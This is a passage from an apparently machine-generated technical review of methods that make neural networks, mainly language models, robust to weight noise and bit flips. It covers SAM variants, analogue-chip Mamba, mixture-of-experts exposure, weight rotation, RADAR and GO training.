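*Lookbehind-SAM* (Mordido, Malviya and colleagues, 2024) extends SAM by taking several uphill steps. It uses the slopes from each step to update a temporary copy of the weights, then moves the original weights part of the way towards that copy. The paper also combines this method with ASAM, a version of SAM that allows larger weights to change more. Making a weight larger therefore also makes its disturbance larger, which avoids the problem of fixed-size noise.

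The new method preserved the most accuracy in their networks under relative noise. But these networks classify images and have at most a few tens of millions of weights. The researchers also recalculated some normalization statistics after adding the noise, which repairs part of the damage, and standard language models have no such statistics. The result is therefore only indirect evidence that the method would make a language model more tolerant.

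### Weights on analogue chips

Feng, Zhou and colleagues studied noise in order to run Mamba on analogue chips, and looked for the parts that most need protection.

Mamba updates its running summary at every token by multiplying the old contents by a factor and adding new information. In the 130-million-parameter model, noise in the weights that set this factor did little harm, even though errors in it could build up over a long text. This may be because the factor is e^(ΔA), where Δ is a step size and A is a negative number. If ΔA is −0.01, half the old information is left after 69 tokens. Making A 5% larger in magnitude shortens this only to 66 tokens.

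The output projections were much more fragile, and the last blocks were more sensitive than the others. Bit-flip tests on transformers showed similar weak points. To protect the last output projection, Feng, Zhou and colleagues split its matrix W into three factors, W = UΣVᵀ. The analogue chip stores the product UΣ, while ordinary digital hardware multiplies by V without noise.

They claim that this reduces perplexity by up to 99.57%, but by their formula, that figure is the share of the noise-induced rise in perplexity that the method removed. The benefit varies greatly. At the highest noise level, the method removed 78% of the rise in the largest Mamba-2 model but only 6% in the largest Mamba model.

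The method may not save much work either. With the dimensions given in the paper, V has as many entries as the original matrix unless the engineers discard some. If they keep them all, digital hardware could run the whole original matrix with about the same amount of work and no noise.

### Architecture and number format

Gemma-2's extra normalization of each block's output should also help against enormous weights. If a bit flip made one entry of that output 10³⁰, the model would lose most of the block's contribution but keep what earlier blocks had added. The bit-flip experiments don't compare models with and without this normalization, so its benefit remains a prediction.

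Mixture-of-experts models have a different advantage, because a damaged expert affects only the tokens that use it. This helps less in long answers. If each token uses 8 of a layer's 128 experts, chosen at random, the chance that a given expert takes part within T tokens is

1 − (15/16)ᵀ

In a mixture-of-experts model where each token uses one-sixteenth of the experts in a layer, chosen evenly and independently, the chance that a damaged expert has been used is 48% after 10 tokens and 99.8% after 100. The damaged expert may well play no part in a one-word answer, but it will almost certainly affect a page of text. The harm may be small if only a few tokens use it, unless it is one of the "super experts" that the model can't work without.

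Whole-number formats protect against bit flips, but there is no good evidence that they help against noise added after rounding.

### Rotating the weights

Rotation spreads very large inputs over many positions, so that a flip in a weight that multiplies one of them is less likely to ruin the model. The simplest version replaces two inputs, a and b, with

(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

The operation turns inputs of 6 and 0 into 4.24 each. Repeating it with two more zeros gives four values of 3. After ten rounds, the original 6 is spread over 1,024 values, each with a size of 6/32, or 0.19. Most of the inputs next to the outlier in the OPT-125M layer that Liu and Chen examined were no larger than that.

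The model's output stays the same because engineers rotate the weights to match. If x is the input vector, W the weight matrix and Q the rotation, then

xW = (xQ)(QᵀW)

since QQᵀ changes nothing. Engineers compute QᵀW once and round it to int8. Only the inputs need rotating while the model runs.

Rotation removes the rare large errors that random flips cause, but it leaves the average squared error unchanged. Suppose a flip changes one of 1,024 weights by δ, and one input is 6 while the rest are 0. Before rotation, the error is 6δ in one case out of 1,024 and zero otherwise. After a rotation that spreads the input evenly, the error is always 0.19δ. The mean squared error is 0.035δ² in both cases. Rotation also gives no protection against absolute Gaussian noise, because the effect of that noise depends only on the length of the input vector, which rotation doesn't change.

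Liu and Chen mix the largest inputs over the most positions and others over fewer, but this refinement made no difference against random flips. They also tested QuaRot, an existing quantization method that rotates all inputs fully. Neither method failed in 1,000 trials on any of four models, and their worst perplexities were almost identical.

For most of these models, the absence of failures is weak evidence of improvement, because a model that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 37% chance of not failing in the next 1,000. The failure counts alone show a clear improvement only for Qwen2.5-7B, which had failed 34 times. For the others, the worst perplexities are better evidence. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the worst perplexity fell from 153 to 12.

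Another defence, RADAR, made things much worse, and every model using it failed in every trial. RADAR checks groups of 512 weights and disables those that appear damaged. At the tested error rate, about 71% of the groups contained at least one flipped bit. The flips alone usually do little harm at this rate, but disabling even a tenth of the groups would delete far more weights than a model can tolerate. RADAR was not designed for such widespread damage.

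Rotation slows models moderately. In four models on an Nvidia H200 chip, it increased the time to process a prompt by 5–14% and the time to generate each token by up to 10%. It increased storage by less than 0.6%.

### Evidence from large models

Liu and Chen tested rotation against random flips in models with up to 7 billion parameters, and against deliberately chosen flips in models with up to 14 billion. Developers have used quantization-aware training in models with around a trillion parameters. The evidence for the other remedies comes from much smaller models, with 127 million parameters for GO and up to 1.4 billion for Mamba.

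GO might not work as well at larger scale. Its training noise of 0.01 exceeds the 0.006 at which Qwen2.5-7B could no longer write working programs, so a large model would have to learn precise skills under noise that destroys them in an ordinary model. Less noise would make this easier but would probably widen the basin less. A model trained on a lot of text may also have less precision to spare. Chen and colleagues expect larger models to have more room for such training, but testing this would take an expensive training run.
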